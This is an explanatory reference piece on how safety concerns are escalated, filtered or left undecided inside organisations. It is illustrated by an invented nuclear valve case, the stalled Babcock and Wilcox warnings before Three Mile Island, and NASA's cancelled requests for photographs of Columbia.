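# How safety concerns are escalated and filtered inside high-hazard organisations and AI developers, and whether the decisions are recorded

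## What is an internal escalation channel, and how can a concern be filtered without being dismissed?

An internal escalation channel is any route inside an organisation by which a safety concern gets from the person who notices a problem to someone who can halt the work. Nuclear power stations, hospitals, chemical works and the companies that build advanced AI systems all rely on staff to notice trouble early, but those staff can seldom halt the work themselves. The channel may be a hotline, a standing committee or a conversation with a supervisor. A safety concern here means a statement, by someone inside the organisation, that something may cause serious harm and that nobody is dealing with it. Anyone who receives the concern along the way and decides what happens to it next is a reviewer, whether they are a clerk who sorts incoming forms or the chief engineer.

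Healthcare research has mostly asked why employees keep quiet. Jones and Kelly (2014), in *Deafening silence?*, argued that this focus does not fit several British hospital scandals. Public inquiries found that staff had tried to raise shortcomings in care, often over a long period, and that their organisations had ignored them. Jones and Kelly wanted researchers to study organisations that ignore concerns as well as those where staff stay silent. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* draws a similar lesson from the inquiries but adds that many professionals do stay silent. Inquiries look only at places where something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often ordinary hospitals ignore concerns.

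### From the engineer to the plant manager

In nuclear power, a vendor supplies the reactor, a licensee is the firm licensed to run it, and a public regulator oversees both. The US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), holds licensees responsible for meeting its requirements even when contractors do the work, a policy it restated in its *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005). A vendor's engineer may therefore understand a fault better than anyone at the plant but have no authority to shut the plant down.

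In an invented case, Mara, a test engineer at a licensee, times a valve that must close within ten seconds if a cooling pipe breaks. In three successive tests it takes six, seven and nine seconds, so it passes each time. Mara suspects that the valve is starting to stick and will miss the limit in cold weather. The plant manager plans to restart the reactor on Friday and is the only person who can delay it.

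Before speaking to anyone, Mara first has to decide whether a valve that keeps passing its tests is a concern at all, and whether it is hers to raise. *What counts as a voiceable concern*, an interview study in three hospitals, describes this decision as a matter of discretion rather than objective criteria. It depended on how certain people were that something was wrong, whether the problem lay in a system or in a colleague's conduct, how forgivable it seemed and how normal it had become. If everyone at the plant knows the valve is slow, Mara may drop the matter before any reviewer hears of it.

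Suppose she mentions the valve over lunch instead. Her colleagues agree that it is odd, but the matter may end there. According to *Why Talking Is Not Cheap*, an article on informal talk about medical mishaps, complaints aired this way are likely to be taken for gossip. So she tells her supervisor, who becomes the first reviewer. He can take the concern to the plant manager himself, tell her to keep an eye on the valve, or tell her to enter the concern in the corrective action programme, the plant's system for logging, ranking and resolving reported problems.

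A screener there reads her entry along with many others and ranks it. The NRC advises that safety should be a primary factor in the ranking, but an entry about a valve that has repeatedly passed its tests looks like routine maintenance, and a low rank may delay any evaluation until well after Friday. If the screener ranks it high, an engineer in the valve group reviews it. He does not know how the valve behaves in the cold, so he writes to the vendor and waits for a reply.

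On Thursday the plant manager gets a one-line summary that closing times are within limits and the trend is under evaluation. The summary is accurate but leaves out the cold weather, which was the point of Mara's concern. The manager starts the reactor without deciding whether Mara was right. Nobody has told her that she is wrong, and she may hear nothing more. The NRC recommends timely feedback to the person who raised the concern and some form of appeal, but nobody has made a decision that Mara could appeal.

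### Formal, informal and undefined routes

A formal channel, such as the corrective action programme, has a written procedure. Some plants also run an employee concerns programme, a formal channel outside the line of management for staff who do not want to use the normal channel. Informal routes, such as a conversation, memo or chat message, have no written procedure.

Formal and informal channels each miss a different kind of concern. For *Making soft intelligence hard*, Martin, Aveling and colleagues (2018) interviewed 165 people in three hospital organisations in two countries, 57 of them leaders or senior managers and 108 frontline staff. The leaders wanted to hear concerns and steered them towards formal systems. Frontline staff worried that they would have to turn a suspicion into hard evidence, and that a colleague might lose their job once a procedure started, so some didn't report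 concerns through those systems. They were much happier to report problems with equipment than with people, so Mara's valve is an easier case than most. Staff also raised vaguer worries informally and often settled them on the spot, but where they got used to handling everything locally, they could come to tolerate unacceptable conduct.

These accounts come from volunteers at large teaching hospitals, and Martin and colleagues could not check them against what people did. *What counts as a voiceable concern* appears to use the same 165 interviews, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

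A route is undefined if nobody has settled who must receive the concern, decide on it or answer it. An informal talk with a supervisor can be a defined route, because both people may know that the supervisor must reply. A numbered memo to eleven people can stall between departments indefinitely if none of them is responsible for answering it, as a senior engineer's warning did at the reactor vendor Babcock and Wilcox before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

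*Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare* (Järvinen, Suhonen and Wiisak, 2026) reviewed 14 empirical studies and found several faults in hospitals' channels. Some staff did not know about the channels or could not understand them, and accountability within them was unclear. In some cases, employees had presumed that a formal system existed when there was none. Most of the studies were qualitative and eight were British, so the review cannot show how common these faults are.

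All of these routes stay inside the organisation. Whistleblowing to outsiders, such as a regulator, a legislator or a newspaper, is a separate act. Järvinen and colleagues also use "whistleblowing" for reports made through designated internal channels, when someone turns to those channels because the ordinary ones seem useless or unsafe. They reserve the term for reports of wrongdoing, but some safety concerns, including Mara's, accuse no one.

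Nuclear workers may take a concern straight to the regulator, according to ISHN's *Defining a safety conscious work environment*, a trade-press copy of the NRC's answers to common questions. The NRC encourages them to tell their employer first, reasoning that the employer has primary responsibility for safe operation and is best placed to act quickly.

Rules that protect whistleblowers mostly forbid retaliation. That protection matters, but it would not have helped Mara, who faced no retaliation but never got a response. The NRC's 1996 policy statement does call for a response. It describes a workplace where people feel encouraged to raise concerns and where managers promptly review them, rank them by safety significance, resolve them and report back.

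### Dismissal and six forms of filtering

A reviewer dismisses a concern by deciding that it is wrong or does not matter, and then closing it. The valve engineer would have dismissed Mara's concern if he had written that cold weather cannot affect this type of valve and closed the entry, and he might have been right to do so.

A filtering decision is a reviewer's choice, or failure to choose, that stops, delays, narrows or redirects a concern without finding it wrong. Filtering decisions take at least six forms, according to this reference's own grouping.

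| Form | What the reviewer does | What the reviewer can truthfully say later |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Passes the concern to someone who has no duty to answer it | "I sent it to the vendor." |
| Deferral | Puts off the decision until there is more study | "We are still looking at the trend." |
| Return | Sends the concern back because it came through the wrong channel | "I told her to put it in the system." |
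| Reclassification | Treats it as a lesser matter, or as a different kind of matter | "It is in the maintenance queue." |
| Narrowing | Acts on the part that is easy to fix and leaves the rest | "We greased the valve." |
| Silence | Neither answers the concern nor passes it on | "I never ruled it out." |

Returning a concern to the person who raised it can be the friendliest of these filters. A medical director told Martin and colleagues that when a receptionist reports something worrying, the reply is now almost always "Yes, that is a concern; fill out [an incident report]." The director agrees with the receptionist but hands the work back to her. If she never fills out the form, the concern goes no further, and the only senior person who heard it believes it is being dealt with.

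Reclassification is harder to judge, because reviewers have to sort the concerns they receive and some do belong elsewhere. It counts as filtering when the new label decides the outcome without anyone examining the claim. For example, under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), reviewers may conclude that a safety concern raises a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are already making. That conclusion may be correct, but it doesn't establish whether the danger is real.

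Narrowing a concern produces the most convincing evidence of action. The mechanic greases the valve, the next test takes six seconds, and the entry is closed with a repair recorded against it. But nobody has investigated whether the grease will hold in the cold, or whether the identical valve on the other cooling line has the same fault. To guard against this, the NRC advises that evaluations of safety-significant problems should identify their root causes and extent.

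Silence needs no decision at all. Järvinen and colleagues found that organisations commonly disregarded concerns or left them unaddressed.

Steve Rayner's earlier paper *Uncomfortable knowledge* describes four strategies institutions use to keep out knowledge that conflicts with the simplified picture of the world they need in order to act: denial, dismissal, diversion and displacement. The six forms above describe only what one reviewer does with one concern. They leave out dismissal because a reviewer who dismisses a concern has at least ruled on it.

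None of this implies bad faith. Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, argue that ignoring things at work is a matter of degree, often ambiguous and less strategic than many theorists assume, and that some of it is unavoidable because nobody can attend to everything. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how often managers ignore warnings, but it fits the valve case. If every entry at a plant went straight to the manager, the manager could not read them all properly. Some filtering is therefore necessary, and much of it is sensible.

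### What each leaves behind

Filtering can make it hard for an outsider, or Mara herself, to find out afterwards what happened to her concern. A dismissal has an author and usually a reason. If the valve engineer writes that cold does not affect the valve, Mara can cool a spare one and time it, or ask for a second reviewer. If the valve jams in January, anyone can go back to the entry and see which judgement was wrong and who made it. Some dismissals, such as a curt remark in a corridor, leave no record, but closing a concern in a formal system generally means giving a reason.

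Someone whose concern is filtered has much less to challenge than someone whose concern is dismissed, because the reviewer has made no claim to refute. A deferred entry also still shows as open, so the concern appears to be getting attention. Since each reviewer handled only part of the matter, an investigator who later asks who decided to restart a reactor despite a warning may find that, strictly speaking, nobody made that decision.

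In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups complained that the US Bureau of Land Management had failed to stop off-road vehicles from damaging land that it had a duty to keep fit for preservation as wilderness. The Supreme Court held that there was no agency action for a judge to review. The case concerned a lawsuit against a federal agency, but an employee who contests inaction at a plant is in a similar practical position, and first has to show that somebody had a duty to take a particular action.

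A decision record is a lasting note of what someone raised, who decided what, when and why, and what would reopen the matter. Many systems record only that a concern arrived. Mara's entry would then have a number, a date, the words "valve closing time, upward trend" and the status "open", which would prove only that she spoke. A decision record would read more like this: "Mara believes the valve will take more than ten seconds to close in freezing weather. On Thursday the plant manager chose to restart without a repair, because the valve took nine seconds in the last test and the forecast is mild. The matter reopens if the valve takes longer than nine seconds in any test or the forecast drops below freezing."

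In that version, the manager has still deferred the question and may be wrong. But someone is responsible for the deferral, a set condition will end it, and Mara can dispute the forecast.

In the hospital interviews, staff reported holding back when a formal system required them to document and prove a half-formed worry. With a decision record, the reviewer does most of the writing, and can note that a concern is vague and say what he did about it. But some people will speak only if nobody takes notes, and Järvinen and colleagues found that informal channels were deemed essential in complex cases for that reason. A reviewer who promises to keep no note of a conversation will have difficulty recording what he decided to do about the concern.

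## How did warnings stall at Babcock and Wilcox before the Three Mile Island accident?

Babcock and Wilcox supplied the reactors at both Davis-Besse, near Toledo in Ohio, and Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg in Pennsylvania. On 24 September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse cut back the emergency cooling water while their reactor was leaking. The incident did no serious damage, but it led to the memo to eleven people that stalled at Babcock and Wilcox. On 28 March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island also cut back the emergency cooling water during a leak, and part of the core melted.

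In the eighteen months between the Davis-Besse incident and the Three Mile Island accident, engineers at the company's offices in Lynchburg, Virginia, worked out what had gone wrong at Davis-Besse. One of them warned in writing that the same mistake at full power could damage the core, but no plant received the warning. Two of the engineers, Joseph Kelly and Bert Dunn, testified under oath on 18 July 1979. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island published their testimony, including long passages of questioning about the engineers' memos, in its *Transcript of Proceedings* (1979). The memos are better evidence than the two men's recollections, because both were recalling conversations more than a year old in front of the company's lawyer, and Dunn in particular was often unsure who had told him what.

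### A gauge that read high while the reactor emptied

Both reactors kept their cooling water under enough pressure to stay liquid far above its ordinary boiling point. A tank called the pressuriser, which held water and steam, controlled that pressure. A relief valve on top of it opened if the pressure rose too far, and should then have closed. Operators used the water level in the pressuriser to judge how full the whole system was.

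Davis-Besse was running at less than a tenth of full power when a false signal shut off feedwater, the separate water supply that carries the reactor's heat away. Pressure rose, an operator shut the reactor down by hand, and the relief valve opened. Because a relay was missing, the valve opened and shut at least nine times in quick succession, then broke and stayed open, leaving the reactor with a leak. As the pressure fell, the high-pressure injection pumps, which supply emergency water to keep the core cool during a leak, started automatically.

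Then the water level in the pressuriser rose. The pressure had dropped so far that water elsewhere in the system was boiling, and the steam pushed water into the pressuriser. The system was still losing water, but the operators took the rising level as a sign of recovery and cut back the injection (Kelly remembered them throttling it, while Dunn wrote that they had stopped it). After about twenty minutes they noticed the open relief valve and closed a second valve behind it. When the steam collapsed, the level dropped, and they restarted the pumps and brought the plant under control.

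The accident at Three Mile Island began the same way as the one at Davis-Besse. Feedwater failed, the relief valve stuck open, the level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the injection. Kelly, whom the company sent to both plants, also noted differences. The Three Mile Island operators took more than two hours to discover the open valve, and they turned off all four main coolant pumps, whereas the Davis-Besse operators had kept two running. Three Mile Island also had no backup feedwater for the first eight minutes, though Kelly doubted that this mattered much compared with the leak.

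Commissioner Patrick Haggerty asked what harm leaving the injection on would have done. Kelly answered that the system would fill completely with water, which engineers call "going solid", and push water out through the relief valves while still cooling the core. Dunn was a little more cautious, because water forced through the valves might damage them and start a leak. But he thought a plant could recover from that, and he considered it much less serious than an uncovered core.

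### Seven colleagues and one reply

Four departments at Babcock and Wilcox handled the warning.

| Department | Its work | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| Plant Integration | Making sure that separately designed parts of a plant fitted together | Joseph Kelly, engineer; Bruce Karrasch, manager |
| Emergency core cooling analysis | Showing that emergency cooling would protect the core during a leak | Bert Dunn, manager |
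| Licensing | Running the formal procedure for safety concerns, among other duties | Jim Taylor, manager |
| Nuclear Service | Writing and sending out recommended operating procedures; training also came under it | Don Hallman, manager; Frank Walters |

Kelly spent two days at Davis-Besse. His task was to establish what had happened and when, not why the operators had acted as they did. Back in Lynchburg, he and a colleague presented the sequence of events to about thirty people, including Karrasch and Dunn. Kelly could not remember anyone there asking whether the operators had been right to cut back the injection, and he did not volunteer an opinion. Afterwards, Dunn told him that the same action could have damaged the core under different circumstances.

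A second incident involving high-pressure injection followed at Davis-Besse on 23 October. Kelly visited some of the company's simulator instructors, whom he knew from a job in Florida. They assured him that they taught operators to check pressuriser level, pressure and temperature together before stopping the injection. None of them could explain why the Davis-Besse operators had done otherwise. Kelly left satisfied with the training and concerned only about the written instructions sent to customers. Governor Bruce Babbitt, another commissioner, told him this account sounded too pat. Kelly said he had trusted the instructors and respected their judgement.

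On 1 November 1977 he wrote to seven people: Karrasch, Dunn, Hallman, his own supervisor Eric Swanson, the managers of training and safety analysis, and a member of Hallman's staff. He wondered what guidance, if any, the company should give customers on when they could safely stop the injection. He proposed that operators leave it running until the temperature was steady or falling, the pressuriser level was rising, and the pressure was at least 1,600 pounds per square inch and rising. He closed by asking for the recipients' thoughts.

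Kelly testified that none of the seven recipients gave him their views on the memo, and that he did not ask for them. Dunn remembered it slightly differently. He had wanted a memo like this to start a discussion, and he believed he had given Kelly his views in conversation, though he did not reply in writing. Either way, the memo produced no decision, which counts as silence in the table of filters above. When the commission's counsel went through the list of names, Kelly explained that he copied Karrasch on everything he wrote, and that he had included Dunn and the training manager to keep them informed. So at least three of the seven were sent the memo for information. Only Nuclear Service could have changed the instructions, and each of its two people on the list could assume that the other would deal with it.

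The only written reply came from Frank Walters of Nuclear Service, who was not on the list. In a handwritten letter to Kelly on 10 November, he said he had spoken to training staff and thought the operators at Toledo had responded correctly, considering how and why they had been trained that way. He added that he assumed, and operators were trained to assume, that pressure and pressuriser level would move in the same direction during a leak.

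At Davis-Besse, pressure and pressurizer level had moved in opposite directions. If Walters was right about the training, the company was teaching operators to trust a reading that would mislead them in this kind of accident, and his letter was more alarming than the memo it answered. But the letter contradicted what the instructors had told Kelly, so he assumed that Walters was confused or had asked them the wrong questions. He did not go back to Walters or the instructors. When counsel questioned him, he agreed that he had essentially dismissed the letter. Its only value to him was as a reason to take the problem higher.

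Walters answered a narrower and easier question than the one Kelly had asked. Kelly wanted to know whether the company's guidance was good enough, and Walters told him whether the operators had followed their training. Walters's letter came closer to an outright dismissal than any other reply Kelly received, which also made it the most useful. It contained a definite claim about how leaks behave, and Kelly had the Davis-Besse graphs that could have shown the claim was false.

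### Dunn writes to Licensing

Dunn saw nothing happen for three months. On 9 February 1978 he wrote to Jim Taylor, the manager of Licensing, copying ten others, including Kelly, Karrasch and three people in Nuclear Service. He chose Taylor because he thought Taylor was influential, cared about safety and could, as he put it, start the ball rolling.

Dunn (1978), in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, stated directly that the company had not given customers enough guidance, whereas Kelly had only wondered whether they had enough. He explained why a high reading in the pressuriser had not proved that the system was full, and noted that Davis-Besse had been fortunate to be running at low power with nearly fresh fuel. He thought that at full power, with fuel that had been in use for a while, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, with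 possible fuel damage.

Dunn also wrote that operators could stop the injection only if the low-pressure system had for ten minutes steadily supplied more water than the high-pressure pumps could, or if the reactor was back at its normal pressure with its temperature at or below normal. This was stricter than Kelly's rule, because Dunn was not convinced that a pressure of 1,600 pounds guaranteed a system full of water. He ended by calling the matter very serious and asking for prompt correction. He told the commission that he had used strong words because he had seen no action.

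Overload can excuse some filtering, but Dunn and Kelly had rarely written memos like this. Dunn thought he or his unit might have written four or five in the previous few years, and could recall only two. Kelly had never proposed sending an instruction to customers.

Taylor did not answer in writing. Dunn had a faint memory, "a ghost", of a telephone call in which Taylor said he was redirecting the memo to Nuclear Service. Taylor later told him this was because Dunn had sent it to the wrong place. The remedy was a change of procedure, and Nuclear Service handled those. Taylor's referral also reclassified the warning from a safety matter to a procedural one.

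The decision had some merit. Nuclear Service did draft the instructions, and one of its staff visited Dunn within days. Dunn was not certain who it was, but colleagues thought it was probably a man named Goslow. The visitor asked how Dunn had reached his prediction, and by the end of the conversation was deferring to his judgement. They mostly discussed wording. Nuclear Service wanted a rule that was easier to apply, and they agreed that operators should keep the injection on for a set number of minutes, and then until the water was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point at the current pressure.

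On 16 February Dunn wrote to Taylor again to say that he and Nuclear Service had agreed on a rule. Kelly received a copy and considered the problem solved. Dunn assumed that the instructions would now go to the plants, because he saw no other way to put the rule into effect. He discussed no difficulties with Nuclear Service over the next six months, and he later told the commission's chairman, John Kemeny, that he had not been concerned.

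Dunn and Kelly, the two people most worried about the problem, had now stopped pushing. Dunn had persuaded Nuclear Service of the danger and had a sound rule in writing a week after his first memo, but Nuclear Service did not send it. Taylor's referral had got the warning to the people who could write the instruction, but had taken it away from the department that ran the company's formal procedure for following a safety concern through to the end. That drawback was easy to miss in February. Neither Dunn nor Kelly noticed when Nuclear Service let the matter rest.

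### Hallman's two questions

On 3 August 1978 Don Hallman of Nuclear Service wrote to Bruce Karrasch, the manager of Plant Integration. Hallman's department had sent customers no instructions because it had unresolved concerns. He wanted someone to evaluate whether the pressure would jump before the relief valves opened if the pumps kept running until the system went solid, and whether that could damage the reactor's cooling system. He also wanted an evaluation of what a surge of water would do to the pipes and the tank behind the relief valve. But he also noted that the earlier memos suggested the core might be uncovered if the existing policy continued.

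Hallman was holding back the instruction until someone had studied its side effects. He had sent his questions in a memo to a manager who had attended Kelly's presentation and received both Kelly's memo and Dunn's first one. Hallman's memo also listed Dunn for a copy, but Dunn did not remember seeing it before the accident. When commission counsel asked how he had reacted to it, Dunn said, "I don't think my reaction is printable." The memo was one of his first signs that the instructions had never gone out. He told the commission that receiving his copy would have given him a chance to press for action again.

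Dunn could have answered Hallman, too. Dunn considered the questions worth evaluating, but he did not believe the consequences could be bad enough to change the rule. A burst tank could be replaced, and he put the survival of the core first. Hallman may have been right to ask, but by deferring, he treated the existing policy as the safe choice, and Dunn's analysis suggested it was not.

Karrasch told Dunn that he had told Nuclear Service to go ahead with Dunn's instructions. Dunn could give no date for this, did not know whether Plant Integration had ever evaluated the two questions, and called his own evidence on the point hearsay. Nuclear Service sent nothing before the accident. A dated note of a few lines would have shown whether Karrasch gave his approval and Nuclear Service failed to act on it, or whether the approval was too casual for anyone to take as a decision.

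Another opportunity came on 14 February 1979, six weeks before the accident, at a meeting the NRC had called in Lynchburg. It concerned a related fault, in which the pressuriser level could fall below the bottom of the gauge. Dunn attended, as did a representative of Metropolitan Edison, the licensee at Three Mile Island. An NRC official concluded that losing the reading was an operational inconvenience and not a safety concern, as Babcock and Wilcox had hoped. Dunn did not raise the opposite problem, a misleadingly high reading. He still believed the instructions had gone out, but said that was not his reason. He thought his concern would only have diverted a meeting about another kind of event. Dunn later learned that the NRC already had an internal staff memo making nearly the same point as his own. To his knowledge, nobody had passed it to Babcock and Wilcox.

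A week after the accident, on 4 April 1979, Babcock and Wilcox sent its customers the instructions, which drew heavily on Dunn's memo of 16 February. They told operators to leave the injection alone for at least twenty minutes. Some customers objected that this could fill the system solid when there was no leak, a concern close to Hallman's. On 17 April the company issued a revision that let operators stop the injection to keep the pressuriser from overfilling, provided the rest of the system was full of water well below boiling point. Hallman's worry therefore had some merit, and the company resolved it in under two weeks once somebody took it up, after leaving it unresolved for nearly eight months before the accident.

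### The form that nobody filed

Babcock and Wilcox had a formal channel for safety concerns. An employee who suspected a hazard could fill out a "preliminary safety concern" form and send it to Taylor, the manager of Licensing, whose department organised the first discussions and distributed the concern to others. If the company found the concern reportable, a vice president had 48 hours to inform the NRC. Otherwise, the concern could stay inside the company, but somebody still had to resolve it.

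Neither Kelly nor Dunn filed a form, and nothing in their evidence suggests that anyone filed one for them. Kelly had not been sure that there was a safety concern, thought that people such as Dunn were better qualified to judge, and had not sent his memo to anyone in Licensing. Commissioner Harry McPherson read Kelly's sentence about shutting the system down safely after an accident back to him, and asked whether that was not a safety concern. Kelly replied that this was why he had written, but that he had not known whether customers already had the guidance.

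Dunn's reasons were different. He did consider the matter a highly possible danger to a plant, but he preferred to work through memos and personal contact. He would have filed a form if that had failed, but by his own account it never appeared to. He had also sent his memo to the manager who would have received the form. If Taylor had treated the memo as a safety concern in its own right, the missing form would hardly have mattered.

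A form might not have brought a quick decision. Dunn testified that the procedure set no deadlines until after a concern had become reportable, and he thought its main benefit was a more mechanical assurance that someone would resolve the concern. A form could also have sat in Licensing for months, but unlike the February agreement, it would have remained an open item with a department responsible for closing it.

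The changes the company made afterwards suggest where it saw the weaknesses. In April 1980 the NRC accused it of four violations. Babcock & Wilcox (1980) denied all four but paid the penalties attached to two, saying it wanted to avoid long and costly proceedings. It enclosed a revised procedure, which also served to meet 10 CFR Part 21, the federal rule on reporting defects. The revisions were meant to ensure that a safety concern entered the system in whatever form it was first raised, including a memo. The definition of a concern now covered anything that "has or may have safety implications", so an engineer as unsure as Kelly could use the procedure.

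Under the new rules, Licensing called a meeting of the people involved, normally including whoever had raised the concern, to agree how serious it was and who would do what by when. If the concern was not reportable, the evaluation had to include the reasons. Any plan for further action had to specify what would count as finished. An employee who wanted to withdraw a concern had to explain why in a memo and get a manager's agreement. A problem that recurred counted as a new concern. A management directive added priorities, completion dates and a monthly report to department heads. If a serious matter needed action by a customer, Licensing and the managers responsible for that customer had to set a deadline for the customer to commit to acting, and take the matter to senior management if the customer did not commit.

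Most of the new procedure would have applied to the events of 1978. Dunn would have been present when Nuclear Service raised its doubts, and somebody would have had to sign off that the instruction had been sent. The company's letter to the NRC sets out rules and intentions, so it gives little evidence of how well the company followed the procedure. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recommended something similar for the whole industry, with suppliers and utilities setting deadlines for resolving safety questions, penalising failures to meet them, and making sure the answers reached the people who needed them.

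### Another warning, from a customer

In April 1978, two months after Dunn's memos, the company received a report on small leaks by Carl Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility and one of its customers. Among other things, Michelson questioned how operators might respond if the pressuriser level rose while pressure was falling. Babcock and Wilcox took nine months to reply and did not tell its other customers about his concerns.

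Dunn's own unit reviewed the report and came close to dismissing it. Dunn thought it contained nothing new. The company's analyses had either included the effects Michelson described or "bounded" them, meaning that analysts had studied accidents with worse results and found that the core would survive those, and therefore milder ones too.

This finding was reasoned, and its physics may well have been right. In its 1980 reply, Babcock & Wilcox still maintained that later analysis had confirmed it and that no issue from the report remained open. But such a calculation depends on what it assumes about the emergency cooling. When another commissioner, Anne Trunk, asked Dunn why he had not sat in on operator training, he said his unit had assumed that high-pressure injection would continue once it started. He knew from Davis-Besse that operators might turn it off, but he wrongly believed that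 the plants already had instructions telling them not to. If that belief influenced the review, then one stalled warning had made another seem less urgent, though Dunn did not say so.

### What could reach the control room

Operators at Three Mile Island were unlikely to hear about trouble at other plants. The commission found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock and Wilcox plants before the accident, though Kelly recalled reading of a figure nearer twenty. The company had neither told its customers about these failures nor stressed them in its training. One of the nine had happened at Three Mile Island a year before the accident. The licensee responded by fitting an indicator light, but the light showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, and it added to the confusion on the day of the accident.

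Metropolitan Edison received reports of incidents at other plants, but the technical analysts who screened them had no nuclear background and, according to the station manager, no instructions on how to screen. They could filter out an important report without knowing it. They sometimes took several months to pass summaries to designated staff, and the person responsible in the training department often left the summaries for several more months because of other work. That department held one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants. Metropolitan Edison also had no group assigned to receive and act on safety concerns from its own employees.

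The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found a divided system of decision-making at General Public Utilities, Metropolitan Edison's parent company. It also found serious communication failures within and between the companies that had built and ran the plant, and a similar problem at the NRC. The vendor's engineers understood the fault, but the licensee's operators controlled the pumps, and at each step in between someone could assume that the message had already got through.

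### Would the instruction have prevented the accident?

The commission concluded that the warning could have prevented the accident if the company had heeded it. At the hearing, Kelly at first said he could not say that telling the operators about Davis-Besse would have made any difference, because he had thought they already had the right training. Kemeny then asked him to suppose that the operators at Three Mile Island had followed the rule in Kelly's memo of 1 November 1977. Kelly agreed that this would have made a substantial difference and that the accident would have been minor.

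That much is well supported. Under the rule, operators were to leave the injection on unless pressure was rising, and at Three Mile Island it was falling. They could have followed the rule without finding the open relief valve, which took them more than two hours, if they had stopped treating the pressuriser level as sufficient evidence that the reactor was full.

It is less certain that the operators would have followed an instruction sent in 1978. A bulletin from the reactor's own vendor would probably have had more effect than a report about another plant, and Babcock and Wilcox sent such bulletins routinely. But in 1978 Metropolitan Edison misread another of the company's analyses of small leaks and wrote its mistake into the emergency procedure that operators were using on the day of the accident. The version of the instruction that Dunn agreed with Nuclear Service also required operators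 to compare the coolant temperature with the boiling point at the current pressure. Dunn had not considered at the time whether operators normally worked that out, and later supposed that they did not. Babcock and Wilcox later supplied a graph for making the comparison.

Babcock & Wilcox said the operators' response to a later incident at Crystal River, a Florida plant with one of its reactors, suggested that the new guidelines and training were working. But the company had an interest in saying so, and by then every operator in the country had heard about Three Mile Island.

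Whether a notice to operators would have helped also depends on the disagreement that Kelly left unsettled in November 1977. If the instructors were right, operators already knew to check the pressure before cutting the injection, and the crew at Davis-Besse had cut it anyway, so more instructions might have changed little. If Walters was right, operators had learned that level and pressure would move together, and a short notice explaining that the two could diverge might have prevented the mistake operators later made at Three Mile Island. The commission's findings fit Walters's view better, because the crew there had never had specific training in the dangers of water boiling in the core.

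## Did concerns stall in the same way at NASA, Davis-Besse and Fukushima?

The memos at Babcock and Wilcox moved slowly between departments for more than a year. At NASA in January 2003, a flight director called a request for photographs of a damaged shuttle "a dead issue" six days after an engineer first became worried.

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and made a hole in the carbon panels along the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas came through the hole and melted the structure inside. Columbia broke up, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the engineers' concern through emails, console logs and meeting transcripts, so it depends less on memory than the Three Mile Island testimony did.

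### Three requests for a photograph

NASA's photo analysts spotted the strike on 17 January. They had never seen a piece that large hit a shuttle that late in its climb, and none of their cameras showed the damage clearly. The Defense Department could photograph a shuttle in orbit, so engineers and managers asked for its help three times in five days.

| Who asked | Route | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
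| Bob Page, head of the photo analysts, 17 January | In person, to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center | Hale rang a Defense Department representative on 22 January |
| Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, 21 January | By phone, to Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration at Johnson Space Center | Austin rang the Defense Department the same day |
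| Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, 21 January | By email, to Paul Shack in Johnson's engineering directorate | Shack wrote back on 22 January that the shuttle programme was not asking for outside pictures |

Rocha was writing for the Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers who were trying to work out how bad the damage was. Under NASA's procedures, the group should have become a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and managers responsible for it. Nobody made it one, so its members had no defined route for raising concerns.

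Requests for pictures normally went through the engineers supporting mission control to the Mission Management Team, the senior group overseeing the flight. Those managers had taken little part in the debris work, so the engineers asked Rocha to go through his own department instead. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this detour made the pictures look like something the engineers wanted, when they meant that the flight needed them. But Rocha wrote plainly in his email that without better pictures, the answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible", and the engineers would have no way to narrow them down.

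### Cancelled before the analysis was finished

On the morning of 22 January, Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, about the approaches to the military. Ham tried to find out who needed the pictures by asking several senior managers whether they had a "requirement" for them, and they all said no. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and she later said publicly that she had not known its members wanted images. A NASA liaison officer withdrew Hale's request within ninety minutes of the military receiving it.

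Ham did not yet have a finding that the wing was safe, and the Debris Assessment Team was not due to report for another two days. Later that morning she emailed Austin and Ralph Roe, who managed the shuttle's engineering office, to ask whether they could say that foam was too light ever to do dangerous damage. Austin's answer began with "NO". Roe doubted it and consulted Calvin Schomburg, a specialist in the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Schomburg replied that a big enough piece could lead to a hole burning through the skin and the loss of the crew, though he expected only a shallow gouge this time.

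NASA staff wrote a good deal about the cancellation but gave different reasons. The liaison officer told the military that NASA had found resources of its own. Someone noted in the engineering support room's log that three managers saw no need for the Air Force to look. According to one person's private notes, Ham said that nobody could do anything about damage even if they saw it, and that the programme did not want to spend the resources. The next day, a NASA liaison thanked the military for its quick response and asked it to make sure that future requests came through official channels. These notes show that somebody stopped the request, but they are not a decision record, because none of them sets out what the engineers had asked, why the answer was no and what would reopen the matter.

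The engineers learned only the result. A contractor manager told the team's other leader that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. They needed pictures to establish how bad the damage was, but could not get them until they had done so.

Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. On 23 January an official in mission operations offered to pursue the pictures through her own channels, but he declined because he thought the managers had made up their minds. Ham had refused partly in response to the earlier request that Hale had taken up at Kennedy. The team never realised that she had not meant her refusal as a final answer to its own request.

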